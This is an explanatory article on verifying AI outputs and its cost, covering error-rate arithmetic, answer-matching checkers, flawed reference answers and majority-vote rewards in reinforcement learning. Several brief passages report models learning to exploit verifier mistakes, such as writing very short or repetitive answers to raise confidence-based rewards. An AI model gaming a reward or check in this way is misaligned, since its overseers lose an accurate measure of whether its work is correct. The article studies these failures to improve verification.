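# How the correctness of AI outputs is verified, and what verification costs

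## What a verification signal is and how its cost is counted

Verifying an AI output means deciding whether it is correct. The output may be a number, a computer program, a proof, a diagnosis or a plan for an experiment. AI systems produce candidate answers so quickly that checking an answer can take more time and money than producing it. Developers also have to verify very large numbers of outputs to train these systems.

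A verification signal is any evidence that helps decide whether an output is correct, such as a match with a known answer, a passed test or a physician's opinion. A verifier is anything that turns an output into a verdict or a score. It may be a program, a person, another model or a laboratory experiment. A verifier works from a specification, which is a written or formal statement of what a correct output must satisfy. Sometimes the specification is just a reference answer, which people take to be correct and compare with the output.

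### From a request to a result in use

Suppose some customers of an online shop paid twice for one order, and the owner asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to fix the bug. Her intent is that nobody pays twice by accident and that everything else keeps working. Someone, perhaps the agent itself, turns this intent into a specification, which consists of a short description of the fault and an automated test. The test presses the "pay" button twice within a second and passes only if there is a single charge. The check runs this test and the shop's older tests on the changed code and produces a verdict, pass or fail. The last step is the use, in which the owner releases the new code to her customers.

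Errors can enter at any step. The test may miss the intent. For example, a fix that blocks any second identical order for an hour would pass the test but turn away a customer who wanted two. The check may also implement the specification badly. For instance, the tests may use a simulated payment service that answers instantly, when the fault appears only if the service is slow. A script may misread a crashed test run as a clean one and report a pass. Even a correct verdict can fail to help if the owner releases the tested change together with an untested one, or overrides a failure because a sale starts tomorrow.

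Language models can correctly judge an answer to be wrong and still use it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured separately whether a model could judge a proposed answer and whether it then used that answer. On logic problems, models that correctly rejected a wrong answer when asked to judge it still adopted it in 93 to 100% of cases when a user or tool supplied it during problem-solving. A verifier's accuracy when tested alone is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the whole process, from what the user wanted to the effect of using the output.

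A verdict has three main uses. Developers can use it to reward a model in training. A system can use it to choose among several outputs, for example by generating twenty bug fixes and keeping the one with the highest score. A person or an organisation can use it to decide whether to accept a result. A verifier that scores everything too generously may still rank the best of the twenty fixes first, so it can be good enough for choosing a fix even if it is useless for deciding whether to accept one. In training, the same verifier scores a model's outputs many times, and the model can learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

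Verification can also depend on information that only some people have. The essay *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with tests included, from problems that people can check only with privileged information, such as competition mathematics with an answer key. A developer who has the key can verify a million training attempts, but the verifier used in training doesn't help a user with a new problem, because she has no key for it.

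Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the type of training that relies most directly on automatic verdicts. The developer collects tasks whose results a program can check, and the model makes several attempts at each. The program gives every attempt a reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats over many tasks. Nobody has to demonstrate a solution or grade the attempts by hand, and the model can find methods that nobody showed it. However, the reward covers only what the program measures. Common variants compare attempts at the same task, so they get no signal from a task on which all attempts pass or all fail.

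### Error rates and what an acceptance is worth

A verifier has two error rates. Its false positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. In an example from Kawada and Kellis, the problem is 4 × 28 + 15, and the correct answer is 127. A very quick check uses only the last digits. Since 4 × 8 + 5 is 37, the answer must end in 7, so the check rejects 138 but accepts 137. Its false negative rate is zero because it never rejects the correct answer, but it accepts every wrong answer that ends in 7.

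Users usually want to know something that neither rate tells them, namely how likely an accepted output is to be correct. That depends also on how many of the outputs were correct before anyone checked them. Write *p* for the share of outputs that are correct, *a* for the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts (one minus the false negative rate) and *f* for the false positive rate. Accepted correct outputs then make up *pa* of the total and accepted incorrect ones (1 − *p*)*f*, so that

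share of accepted outputs that are correct = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If a verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs and 5% of incorrect ones, the share of its accepted outputs that are correct depends on how many of the outputs it checks are correct. When 30% of 1,000 outputs are correct, it accepts 270 of the 300 correct outputs and 35 of the 700 incorrect ones, so 88.5% of the accepted outputs (270 of 305) are correct. On a much harder task, where only 2% of 1,000 outputs are correct, it accepts 18 of the 20 correct outputs and 49 of the 980 incorrect ones, so only 26.9% of the accepted outputs (18 of 67) are correct.

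The verifier is the same in both cases. On the harder task, most of the outputs it accepts are wrong. Generating more attempts until one passes does not help, because an accepted output still has only a 26.9% chance of being correct. Accepting every correct output would raise that chance only to 29%. The false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2% to raise it to 90%. A verifier's quoted accuracy therefore means little unless we know how difficult the test tasks were.

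### The cost of one accepted correct output

Verification has four kinds of cost. Setup cost is incurred once, before any check can happen, for work such as writing tests or collecting reference answers. Cost per check is the money, computation or expert time that each additional verdict takes. Delay is the time between an output and its verdict. The cost of wrong verdicts includes the loss of correct work that the verifier rejects and the damage caused by incorrect work that it accepts.

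Three of these quantities combine into a simple price. If a developer generates and checks *N* outputs, the total bill is *N* times the cost of generating and checking one, plus the setup cost. The number of accepted correct outputs is *N* × *p* × *a*. Dividing the bill by that number gives

cost per accepted correct output = (generation + check + setup/*N*) / (share correct × share of correct outputs accepted).

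The table applies the formula to an automatic test and a paid expert, using illustrative prices. Both verifiers accept 90% of correct outputs.

| | Automatic check | Paid expert |
|---|---|---|
| Generation, per output | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Check, per output | $0.02 | $60 |
| Setup | $2,000 | $500 |
| Result for 10,000 outputs, 30% correct | $2.67 | $224 |
| Result for 10 outputs, 30% correct | $743 | $409 |
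| Result for 10,000 outputs, 2% correct | $40 | $3,364 |

With ten outputs, the expert is the cheaper verifier because the $2,000 cost of writing tests is spread over only ten checks. At these prices, the two cost the same at about 25 outputs, and beyond that the automatic check is cheaper by a quickly growing margin. The last row shows that hard tasks multiply every cost, because the developer pays to generate and check about fifty outputs for each correct one.

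The formula accounts for wrongly rejected work, through the share of correct outputs accepted, but it leaves out delay and the harm from wrong acceptances. Either can reverse the ranking. If each expert check takes half an hour, 10,000 checks take 5,000 hours, more than two years of one person's working time. If the automatic check accepts 5% of incorrect outputs and the expert only 1%, and 30% of outputs are correct, the automatic check lets through 0.13 incorrect outputs for every correct one, against 0.03 for the expert. Over 10,000 outputs, the expert is then worth the money if each wrong acceptance does more than about $2,100 of damage. That much damage is quite plausible for a fault in a payment system, but not for a typing error on a web page.

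Automatic checks vary widely in price. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) recorded the cost of checking formal mathematical statements with several automated methods, most of which call a language model. The methods with paid model calls cost $0.006 to $0.204 per statement and took about 3 to 77 seconds. These small costs add up when an agent works in many steps. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), having a model check every step of a coding agent's run made the total cost 2.1 to 3.9 times that of a run without a verifier. Checks can offset their cost by steering the agent to a shorter run. When a model verified its own work on 15% of steps, runs had to become 22% shorter to break even, but the largest reduction observed was 19%.

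Catching an error also creates work. In the table, the model makes another cheap attempt after an output is rejected. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the other common case, in which a worker redoes the task by hand. The expected cost of this rework is the chance that the AI output is wrong, times the chance that the check catches the error, times the worker's cost of doing the task. If the AI is wrong 30% of the time, the check catches 95% of its errors and the task costs the worker $200, rework adds an average of $57 per task. A more thorough check increases rework because it catches more errors, but fewer errors then reach customers.

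For software, *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) defines the "Verification Tax" as spending on automated tests, human review, security checks and rework, divided by the cost of generating the code. According to the paper, a low ratio shouldn't be treated as a success, since a team can get one by skipping the tests.

### Verifier's law, and tasks that are no easier to check

Much of the current interest in verification goes back to a claim about training. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and called the two "proportional". He added that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. A task is verifiable in his sense to the extent that it meets five conditions:

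- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes no more than seconds;
- many checks can run at the same time;
- the verdict tracks the quality of the solution closely;
- it is easy to rank solutions by how good they are.

His explanation is that a neural network learns in many small steps. Fast and accurate verdicts allow more steps, with more information in each.

Wei's standard example is sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. He points out that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing for it. With an answer key, a grader can check a competition problem at a glance, and with a good set of tests, a programmer can check someone else's code without reading it line by line. In the cost formula, this preparation raises the developer's setup cost and lowers the cost per check.

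Wei's main evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also remarks that a benchmark without an easy check would struggle to become popular. This weakens the inference considerably, because we can't infer how AI performs on hard-to-check tasks from benchmarks that are almost all easy to check. The word "proportional" is also loose, since there is no unit for verifiability.

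The claim has done better as a prediction about where progress would come fastest. The obvious case is mathematics, where a computer can check a fully formal proof. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalled that in 2022 his distant dream was an AI system that could fill in the details of his informal proofs. Less than five years later, he wrote, AI models were finding the proofs themselves.

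For many tasks, checking an answer is no easier than producing one, and Wei lists several examples. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

Checking that a website like Instagram works properly, which he gives as an example of something any layperson can do quickly, is also harder than it looks. A layperson can see that photographs load but not whether the site leaks passwords, and a check that misses such faults has a high false positive rate on the outputs that do harm. Confirming one reported security hole is usually quick, but confirming that no hole exists means considering everything an attacker might try.

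Mathematics has clearer counterexamples. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. Multiplying two large primes is fast, but someone given only the product has no known fast way, on an ordinary computer, to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

A fair objection to both examples is that the producer could make the check easy by supplying more information. If the producer supplies the two primes, the verifier needs only one multiplication and two quick primality tests. Similarly, a verifier can refuse any program that arrives without a short argument that it stops. The difficulty of checking therefore depends largely on whether the verifier can demand such evidence and whether short evidence exists for the property that matters. It exists for the claim that certain numbers are the factors, but not for the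 claim that a diet is healthy.

### 3-SAT and the gap between checking and finding

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, offers an exact way to compare checking an answer with finding one. Its standard example is 3-SAT. The input is a list of clauses, each of which joins three conditions with "or", such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. A proposed choice is easy to check by going through the clauses one by one. The work grows in proportion to the number of clauses, and the check rejects every wrong choice. Finding a choice by trying them all can take far more work, since *n* variables allow 2^*n* combinations, which is a 31-digit number for a hundred variables.

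P versus NP, the best-known open problem in the field, is whether this difference is real. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Most theorists believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Even from a proof, we would learn less about verification in general than people sometimes assume, because NP contains only problems with an easy check. In 3-SAT, the easy check also applies only to the claim that some choice satisfies the clauses. Nobody knows a form of short evidence that would show, in every case where it is true, that no choice satisfies them.

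For decades theorists worked with a stronger guess, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it. According to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the new algorithm runs in roughly 2^(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*) time, up to constants in the exponent and a modest factor for the input's size. Its exponent grows a little more slowly than *n*. A fast algorithm's exponent would have to grow no faster than the logarithm of *n*, which is much slower still, and P versus NP remains open.

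The refutation narrowed the known gap between finding a solution and checking one, but only in theory. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the paper's faster version of the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. Fortnow expects no version of the algorithm to ever beat the methods that practical 3-SAT programs already use.

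### Whether producing gets cheaper faster than verifying

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that as AI lowers the cost of producing work, the gap between that cost and the cost of checking the work widens. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the task is an expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the result is right, divided by the expert's experience. That time ranges from milliseconds for an error in a program to years for a venture capital investment. All of it counts as a cost because someone remains answerable for the result until the truth is known.

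A firm can safely hand a task to AI when automation costs less than human labour and verification costs less than the firm is willing to spend. Catalini and colleagues expect the number of tasks that meet the first condition to grow faster than the number that meet the second. They also expect competition to push firms into using unverified output. Experts may become scarcer too, because AI takes over the routine work through which juniors learned to recognise mistakes.

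The argument depends heavily on its equations, which include computing power in the cost of producing but not in the basic cost of verifying. A widening gap between the two costs is therefore close to an assumption. One reply is that verification is being automated too. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicted that documents of all kinds would come with machine-made checklists, as proofs and code already come with formal checks and tests. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) gives a working example from formal verification, in which one person directed a group of AI models through 2,087 recorded changes in 37 days. A program checked every proof, and no incorrect proof reached the record.

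Catalini and colleagues accept that AI verifiers would bring the measured cost down with computing power. They argue, however, that a verifier that shares the producer's blind spots will pass the producer's mistakes. That worry is reasonable, but in their model they assume that shared errors are large, without estimating them. It also applies little to proof checkers and test suites, which do not reason as an AI model does.

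The check itself, in the middle of the chain, is the step that has been automated most so far. In *AI with Authority*, the human director attended only to the statements and the design, which is where the errors were, according to the records. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, found the same division in ten mathematical results that OpenAI released in August 2026. The machine-checked proofs came to 20.6 megabytes, and the statements that a person must read came to 55.6 kilobytes. Few people have the expertise to judge whether those statements mean what mathematicians had asked.

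Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can take over this reading, even in principle, because a formal comparison would need a formal version of the informal question, and someone would have to judge that version too. Their argument rules out a proof that a statement matches its intent, but not a fallible verdict from a model, and a human reader's verdict is also fallible. *Beyond LLM Judge* shows that model verdicts already cost only cents. Whether they can replace the expert's depends on their error rates.

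*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) suggests a way to divide the remaining cases by why checking is expensive. If the only reason is that nobody has invested in tools, the cost should fall as the tools improve. If the reason is that the outcome takes years to appear, as with the diet, faster computers will not shorten the wait.

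## Comparing the answer with a reference answer or a majority vote

When someone knows the right answer to a problem, a program can check a model's answer by comparing the two. The result of this comparison is the usual reward in RLVR for mathematics. A model can write the same answer in many ways, and the program has to recognise all of them without accepting answers that are merely similar. When nobody knows the right answer, developers sometimes use the model's most frequent answer as the reference.

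### How a program matches two answers

Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and a model ends a page of reasoning with "so the probability is 0.5." Matching takes three steps.

1. **Extraction.** The program finds the final answer in the text. Developers usually tell the model to put it in a marked place, such as inside the "boxed" command of LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics.
2. **Normalisation.** The program removes differences that carry no meaning, such as extra spaces, dollar signs or a final full stop.
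3. **Equivalence.** The program compares what is left. As strings of characters, "0.5" and "1/2" differ, so a checker that stops there rejects a correct answer. A better one also computes both values and accepts them if they agree within a small tolerance, or uses computer algebra to test whether two formulas are equal.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a program that rewarded a maths model in training for matching reference answers. The program extracts the model's answer, parses it with an open-source library called Math-Verify, and compares the result with the reference as a string. If the strings differ, it uses the library's own equivalence test. The program has to wrap the reference answer in a "boxed" command before parsing it, because parsing it directly can change the expression.

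*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tests answer checkers rather than models. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so any rejection was an error and nobody had to judge it. Four checker configurations accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were meant to handle. The two lowest figures came from the same library, Math-Verify, under different settings, which gave opposite verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs of original and rewritten answers.

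Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the library's default setting, which accepted a LaTeX fraction for 1/2 but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Checkers also failed on rewrites between fractions and decimals, such as 1/2 and 0.5. One wrongly rejected 25.4% of these and another 19.1%.

The configuration that scored 87.3% never rejected a correct rewrite, but crashed or gave no verdict on the rest. Its numerical tolerance of one part in ten thousand also led it to accept wrong answers, such as 10,001 in a counting problem where the reference is 10,000. Xin found that it rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more.

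Models produce some of these rewrites more often than others, so these percentages do not measure how often checkers misjudge real outputs. Xin also made up 2,000 of the reference answers to cover rare forms, and without them the range narrows to 57.5–88.3%. The audit still shows that reported accuracy on a maths benchmark depends heavily on checker settings, which papers rarely state.

### How often matching errs on real outputs

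Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used checkers on an open reasoning model's answers to problems from four maths training sets. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o label which answers were correct, and its labels agreed closely with people's on a sample of 1,000.

In mathematics, each checker's precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was at least 99%. The checkers' weakness was recall, the share of correct answers that they accepted.

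| Checker | Recall, average of four maths sets | Recall, hardest maths set | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face (Math-Verify) | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Many of the rejected answers look obviously right to a person. For example, a checker rejected 45° when the reference was π/4, although the question asked for an angle. It also rejected *n*(*n*−1)(*n*−2)(*n*−3)/24 when the reference was written in the equivalent form "*n* choose 4". Outside mathematics, where answers contain more words and units, precision stayed at 0.98 or above but recall fell sharply.

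Huang and colleagues also found that recall was lower for stronger models. They attribute this to problems that only strong models solve, because the answers to those problems tend to be complicated and therefore hard to match. If that holds generally, a checker that is good enough for one model will reject more correct answers from a stronger one.

Matching costs very little per check because it needs no model call and runs on an ordinary processor. It is also fast (Xin stopped any comparison that took more than five seconds). Most wrong verdicts reject correct outputs, so each accepted correct output costs about 2.7 times as much at a recall of 0.35 as at 0.93. Nearly all the remaining expense is setup, mostly for the reference answers.

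### Who supplies reference answers, and how often they are wrong

For mathematics, developers mostly collect existing answers from competitions, school exercises and earlier datasets. For other subjects, they also search the web. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a large collection of question-answer pairs from web pages. They kept only pairs with answers shorter than seven tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and used a large model to filter out poor ones, which left about 61,000 pairs.

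Copying an existing answer key costs almost nothing. A new hard problem may need an expert to solve it, but that cost is spread over many checks. In the training runs in *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model went through 5,000 problems twelve times and made eight attempts at each problem every time, so each reference answer was used in 96 checks. At an illustrative price of $60 per problem, expert answers would cost $300,000 in total but only about 63 cents per check. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) adds that reliable answers become harder to get at any price as models reach or pass the level of the experts.

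Reference answers are sometimes wrong. Xu and colleagues found three wrong ones while checking rejected answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports much higher rates elsewhere, with errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in 62% of a sample of tasks that ask for a database query. The rates vary so much that developers can't rely on one from another dataset and have to check a sample of their own reference answers.

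A reference can also be right but incomplete. Xu and colleagues describe a problem with an exact answer of 84/13 days and a reference of 6.46, so a strict checker rejects the more precise answer. Gupta and Joshi recount that Zhu and Kang tried to build a set of deliberately wrong labels from a model's answers that had been marked wrong, but 16.4% of these were correct, because some references were incomplete and some equivalence checks failed.

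A wrong reference answer does more harm than a poor matching rule, because the checker rejects every correct attempt and rewards any attempt that repeats the error. Better matching cannot fix this. Gupta and Joshi report that the only remedy that worked was verifying the reference answers again. Even when the reference is correct, a match confirms only the final answer, so a right answer reached by wrong reasoning passes.

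### Asking a small model after a rejection

Matching rules rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one, so it makes sense to double-check only the rejections. Xu and colleagues first measured how many rejections were mistakes. A model made four attempts at each of more than 250,000 maths problems, and a common rule-based checker called Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 of the answers. Two language models compared these with the references, and both judged 38.5% of them correct. The researchers checked 200 of those by hand and agreed that 199 were correct. The 38.5% is a share of the rejections, not the false negative rate, which also depends on how many correct answers the checker accepted.

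TinyV, a very small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, rechecks the answers that Prime Verifier rejects. It sees the question, the reference answer and the answer being checked, and outputs "True" or "False". Adding TinyV lengthened each training step by only 6%. A variant that wrote out its reasoning before the verdict did about equally well but took 53.7 hours of training instead of 18.7.

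With TinyV, the average score on four maths benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for one base model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. Much of the gain came from one benchmark, on which the two models gained 10.0 and 6.4 points. Xu and colleagues built that benchmark from 250 problems that Prime Verifier tends to misjudge. On the other three benchmarks, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 4.8.

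Huang and colleagues tried the same arrangement with a small model that does reason before giving its verdict. Average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training took 25.7% longer. The gain was larger where matching worked less well. After training on general science questions, accuracy on a graduate-level science benchmark was 45.0% with the second check and 41.4% without it.

A second check of this kind can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it can add wrong acceptances. For example, if 300 of 1,000 outputs are correct, a rule with a recall of 0.86 that accepts no wrong answers will reject 42 correct answers and all 700 wrong ones. If the small model then accepts 60% of the 42 and 5% of the 700, it recovers about 25 correct answers and lets in 35 wrong ones. Whether the second check is worth using therefore depends on the small model's false positive rate, which Gupta and Joshi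 point out that Xu and colleagues did not report for TinyV.

Training only on problems with easy-to-match answers avoids the matching problem, but it can make a model less accurate on other problems. Xu and colleagues trained a base model on 5,000 problems with simple, mostly numerical answers. It scored 53.0% on their benchmark of hard-to-match answers, compared with 58.6% when the same base model was trained on problems with messier answers, even though Prime Verifier gave the rewards in both cases.

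### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

Zhou and colleagues removed the matching step altogether. In their method, VeriFree, the model writes its reasoning and stops just before the answer. The program inserts the reference answer there and computes how likely the model was to write exactly that text. This probability is the reward:

reward for reasoning *z* = *P*(*r* | *q*, *z*),

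where *q* is the question and *r* the reference answer.

The formula follows from ordinary answer matching if only one string counts as correct. For a given piece of reasoning, the expected reward is the sum of each possible answer's probability times its reward. The answer *r* has a reward of 1 and every other answer has a reward of 0, so the sum equals *P*(*r* | *q*, *z*). Matching estimates this probability by having the model write an answer and scoring it 0 or 1, while VeriFree computes it directly. The average reward is the same, but VeriFree's reward doesn't depend on which answer the model writes, so the training signal is less noisy.

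Training then makes good reasoning more likely, and makes the reference answer more likely after that reasoning. VeriFree weights the second part by the probability the model already gives the reference answer after the reasoning. Some earlier methods did not use this weight. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the reasoning ends in "7 apples" but the answer is 6. Without the weight, training would push the model to write 6 after an argument for 7.

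They compared VeriFree with training in which a specialised language model did the matching. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many subjects, the results were almost equal:

| Size of base model | Before training | Model as matcher | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| 4 billion | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| 8 billion | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |

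VeriFree mainly reduces the compute and memory needed for each check, because it makes one quick pass over text that is already complete and doesn't keep a second model in memory. It still needs a reference answer for every question, so the setup takes as much work as before. It also can't verify a new result, which has no reference answer.

The method's weakness is that it assumes only one string is correct. If the reference is "1/2" and the model, after flawless reasoning, would write "0.5" 70% of the time and "1/2" 30% of the time, the reward is only 0.3. The experiments favored the method in this respect because Zhou and colleagues had removed all answers of seven tokens or more, and long answers usually allow many more wordings.

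A related method, RLPR, partly addresses this problem by averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens. VeriFree in effect multiplies them, so one unlikely token can bring the reward close to zero. If nine tokens of a ten-token answer each have a probability of 0.9 and the other has a probability of 0.01, the product is about 0.004 and the average is about 0.81.

Gupta and Joshi report how well RLPR's reward separated correct from incorrect responses to general questions, as judged by human labels. The measure is the chance that a random correct response scores higher than a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. RLPR's reward reached about 0.90, compared with 0.61 for a rule-based checker and 0.69 for a model-based one. Rewards of this kind still give too little credit to correct paraphrases. Published results are hard to compare because the same method scores differently when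 papers use different graders for the final evaluation.

### When the majority answer replaces the reference

A developer without reference answers can use a majority vote over the model's own answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt each question 64 times and used the most common final answer as the label. Attempts that matched the label received a reward of 1, and all others received 0. They used 32 of the attempts for training and repeated the vote on every pass, so the labels could improve along with the model. They trained on a benchmark's questions without its answers, then measured accuracy on the same questions.

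On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were, because a reward can be correct even when the label is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 12 and the majority label is 15. An attempt that answers 20 still receives the correct reward, 0. Only attempts that answer 12 or 15 receive the wrong reward.

The model's wrong answers were very scattered, and the most common answer made up only 16.6% of all attempts on average. Most attempts therefore matched neither the label nor the correct answer. On the 37% of questions with a correct label, every reward is right. For 92% of all rewards to be right, about 87% of the rewards on the remaining questions must be right, since 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.87 is about 0.92.

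The 92% is less impressive than it looks because the model answered only 12.9% of these problems correctly before training. A checker that gave every answer 0 would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. When a question's label is wrong, the checker gives 1 to wrong answers that match the label and 0 to correct ones. *TRUER* (2026) also warns that rewarding a wrong consensus can reinforce the errors behind it.

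The gains were nevertheless large. A maths model with 7 billion parameters improved from 12.9% to 40.2% accuracy on AIME 2024, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 easier problems. Training with the true answers did only slightly better on MATH-500. But the same model lost 1.4 points on a graduate-level science benchmark, and one model from another family fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME 2024. A smaller maths model gained 45.4 points on the easiest MATH-500 problems but only 16.8 on the hardest.

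Part of the gain may come from problems the model had seen before. Gupta and Joshi report that the 7-billion-parameter maths model, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model did so for 3.8%. Voting produced a smaller but still substantial gain for a Llama model of similar size, from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500.

Voting removes the work of preparing reference answers but requires more computation per check. On every pass, the model generates twice as many attempts as it trains on, and no attempt can receive its reward until the vote is complete. The harm from wrong verdicts depends mainly on how long training lasts.

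### Why longer training collapses

He et al. trained a small model on about 17,000 maths problems with majority-vote rewards and compared it with a model trained on the true answers. The two did equally well at first, but later the majority reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Nearly every run eventually degraded, even when they varied the main training settings. With the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of the runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within some 260 steps.

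The reason is visible in the mathematics of a single update. Let *p* be the share of attempts that give the majority answer. He and colleagues show that an update carried out fully would change it to

new *p* = *p* × e^(1/β) / (*p* × e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*),

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its previous behaviour. If β is 1 and *p* starts at 0.30, it goes to 0.54, 0.76, 0.90 and 0.96. Real updates go only part of the way, but in the same direction. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the majority answer is correct. If the majority stays the same, the model ends up giving that answer every time.

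Taking more votes does not always correct a wrong majority. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two sources of error. With few attempts, the most common answer in the sample may differ from the one the model would give most often in the long run, and a larger sample corrects that. But the answer the model gives most often may be wrong, in which case a larger sample makes the vote more likely to return that wrong answer. In work by Liao and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 questions and about 73% of AIME 2024 questions.

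*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that voting also discards information, because it reduces dozens of attempts to one label and ignores how the other answers were distributed. A correct answer that comes second gets the same reward as a nonsensical one.

Average accuracy can hide the problems that a model has stopped solving. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines problems on which the correct answer loses its majority and then disappears from the model's attempts. Gupta and Joshi report that three models together lost 21.6% of the problems and newly learned only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. This can happen if a model becomes fully reliable on problems it used to solve most of the time but stops solving those it used to solve occasionally.

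The same method works on small sets. He and colleagues found that training on a few problems changes the model only locally and does not lead to collapse. They also trained a model on one problem at a time, using the model's confidence as the reward instead of a vote. Although the rewards for these problems were mostly wrong, the model learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. Their explanation is that training strengthens whatever answer the model already tends to give, which helps on any problem where that answer is right. The evidence that mostly wrong rewards can help in this way is thin, as it comes from six training problems and two test problems.

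Other rewards use the model's confidence in the same way. The best known, self-certainty, measures how far the model's probabilities for the possible next tokens are from all being equal, averaged over the whole response. A response gets a high reward if the model had high confidence in nearly every token, whether or not the response is correct. In the comparison by He and colleagues, self-certainty and majority voting degraded most slowly. When the reward was the total probability of the response, the model learned to write very short answers, because every additional token lowers that probability. It learned to repeat itself when the reward was low average uncertainty per token.

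### How a few outside checks help

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much less a model improves when all the feedback comes from the model itself. They used logic puzzles in which some people always lie and others never do, and let the model judge its own solutions. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 31.0% of the puzzles before training, at most 44.8% after training on its own verdicts, and 53.3% after training on correct verdicts. One round of training on its own verdicts followed by one on correct verdicts brought it to 53.2%. A model three times as large reached 52.8% without outside feedback, compared with 53.6% with correct verdicts, but only through a compute-intensive procedure in which it repeatedly criticised and revised its solutions.

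Gupta and Joshi describe three ways to add an outside check to majority voting. Chen and colleagues required a proof of the majority answer in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check step by step. One model trained this way averaged 35.40% over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56% for training with the true answers. Liao and colleagues used a verifier with tools, but only 25 to 39% of the answers it accepted were correct. Discarding every answer it rejected did harm, but giving more weight to the votes it accepted beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Weighting only has to favour correct answers on average, because those the verifier wrongly rejects still count in the vote instead of being discarded.

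The third way is to buy some reference answers. Wang and colleagues found that true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if they chose the problems by how unreliable the vote seemed and how much a correction would help. Labelling the same number of randomly chosen problems did not prevent it. At the illustrative price of $60 per answer, labelling a fifth of 5,000 problems would cost $60,000, compared with $300,000 for all of them. But someone has to supply the answers during training. *TRUER* avoids this by training a separate model to correct the rewards. That model is trained on labelled problems from another set, with extra emphasis on cases where the majority was wrong and a minority was right.

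## Running the output against tests and program state

Developers check a model's code by running it and seeing what it does. Comparing the code with a reference answer reveals little about whether it works, because two correct programs can look completely different.

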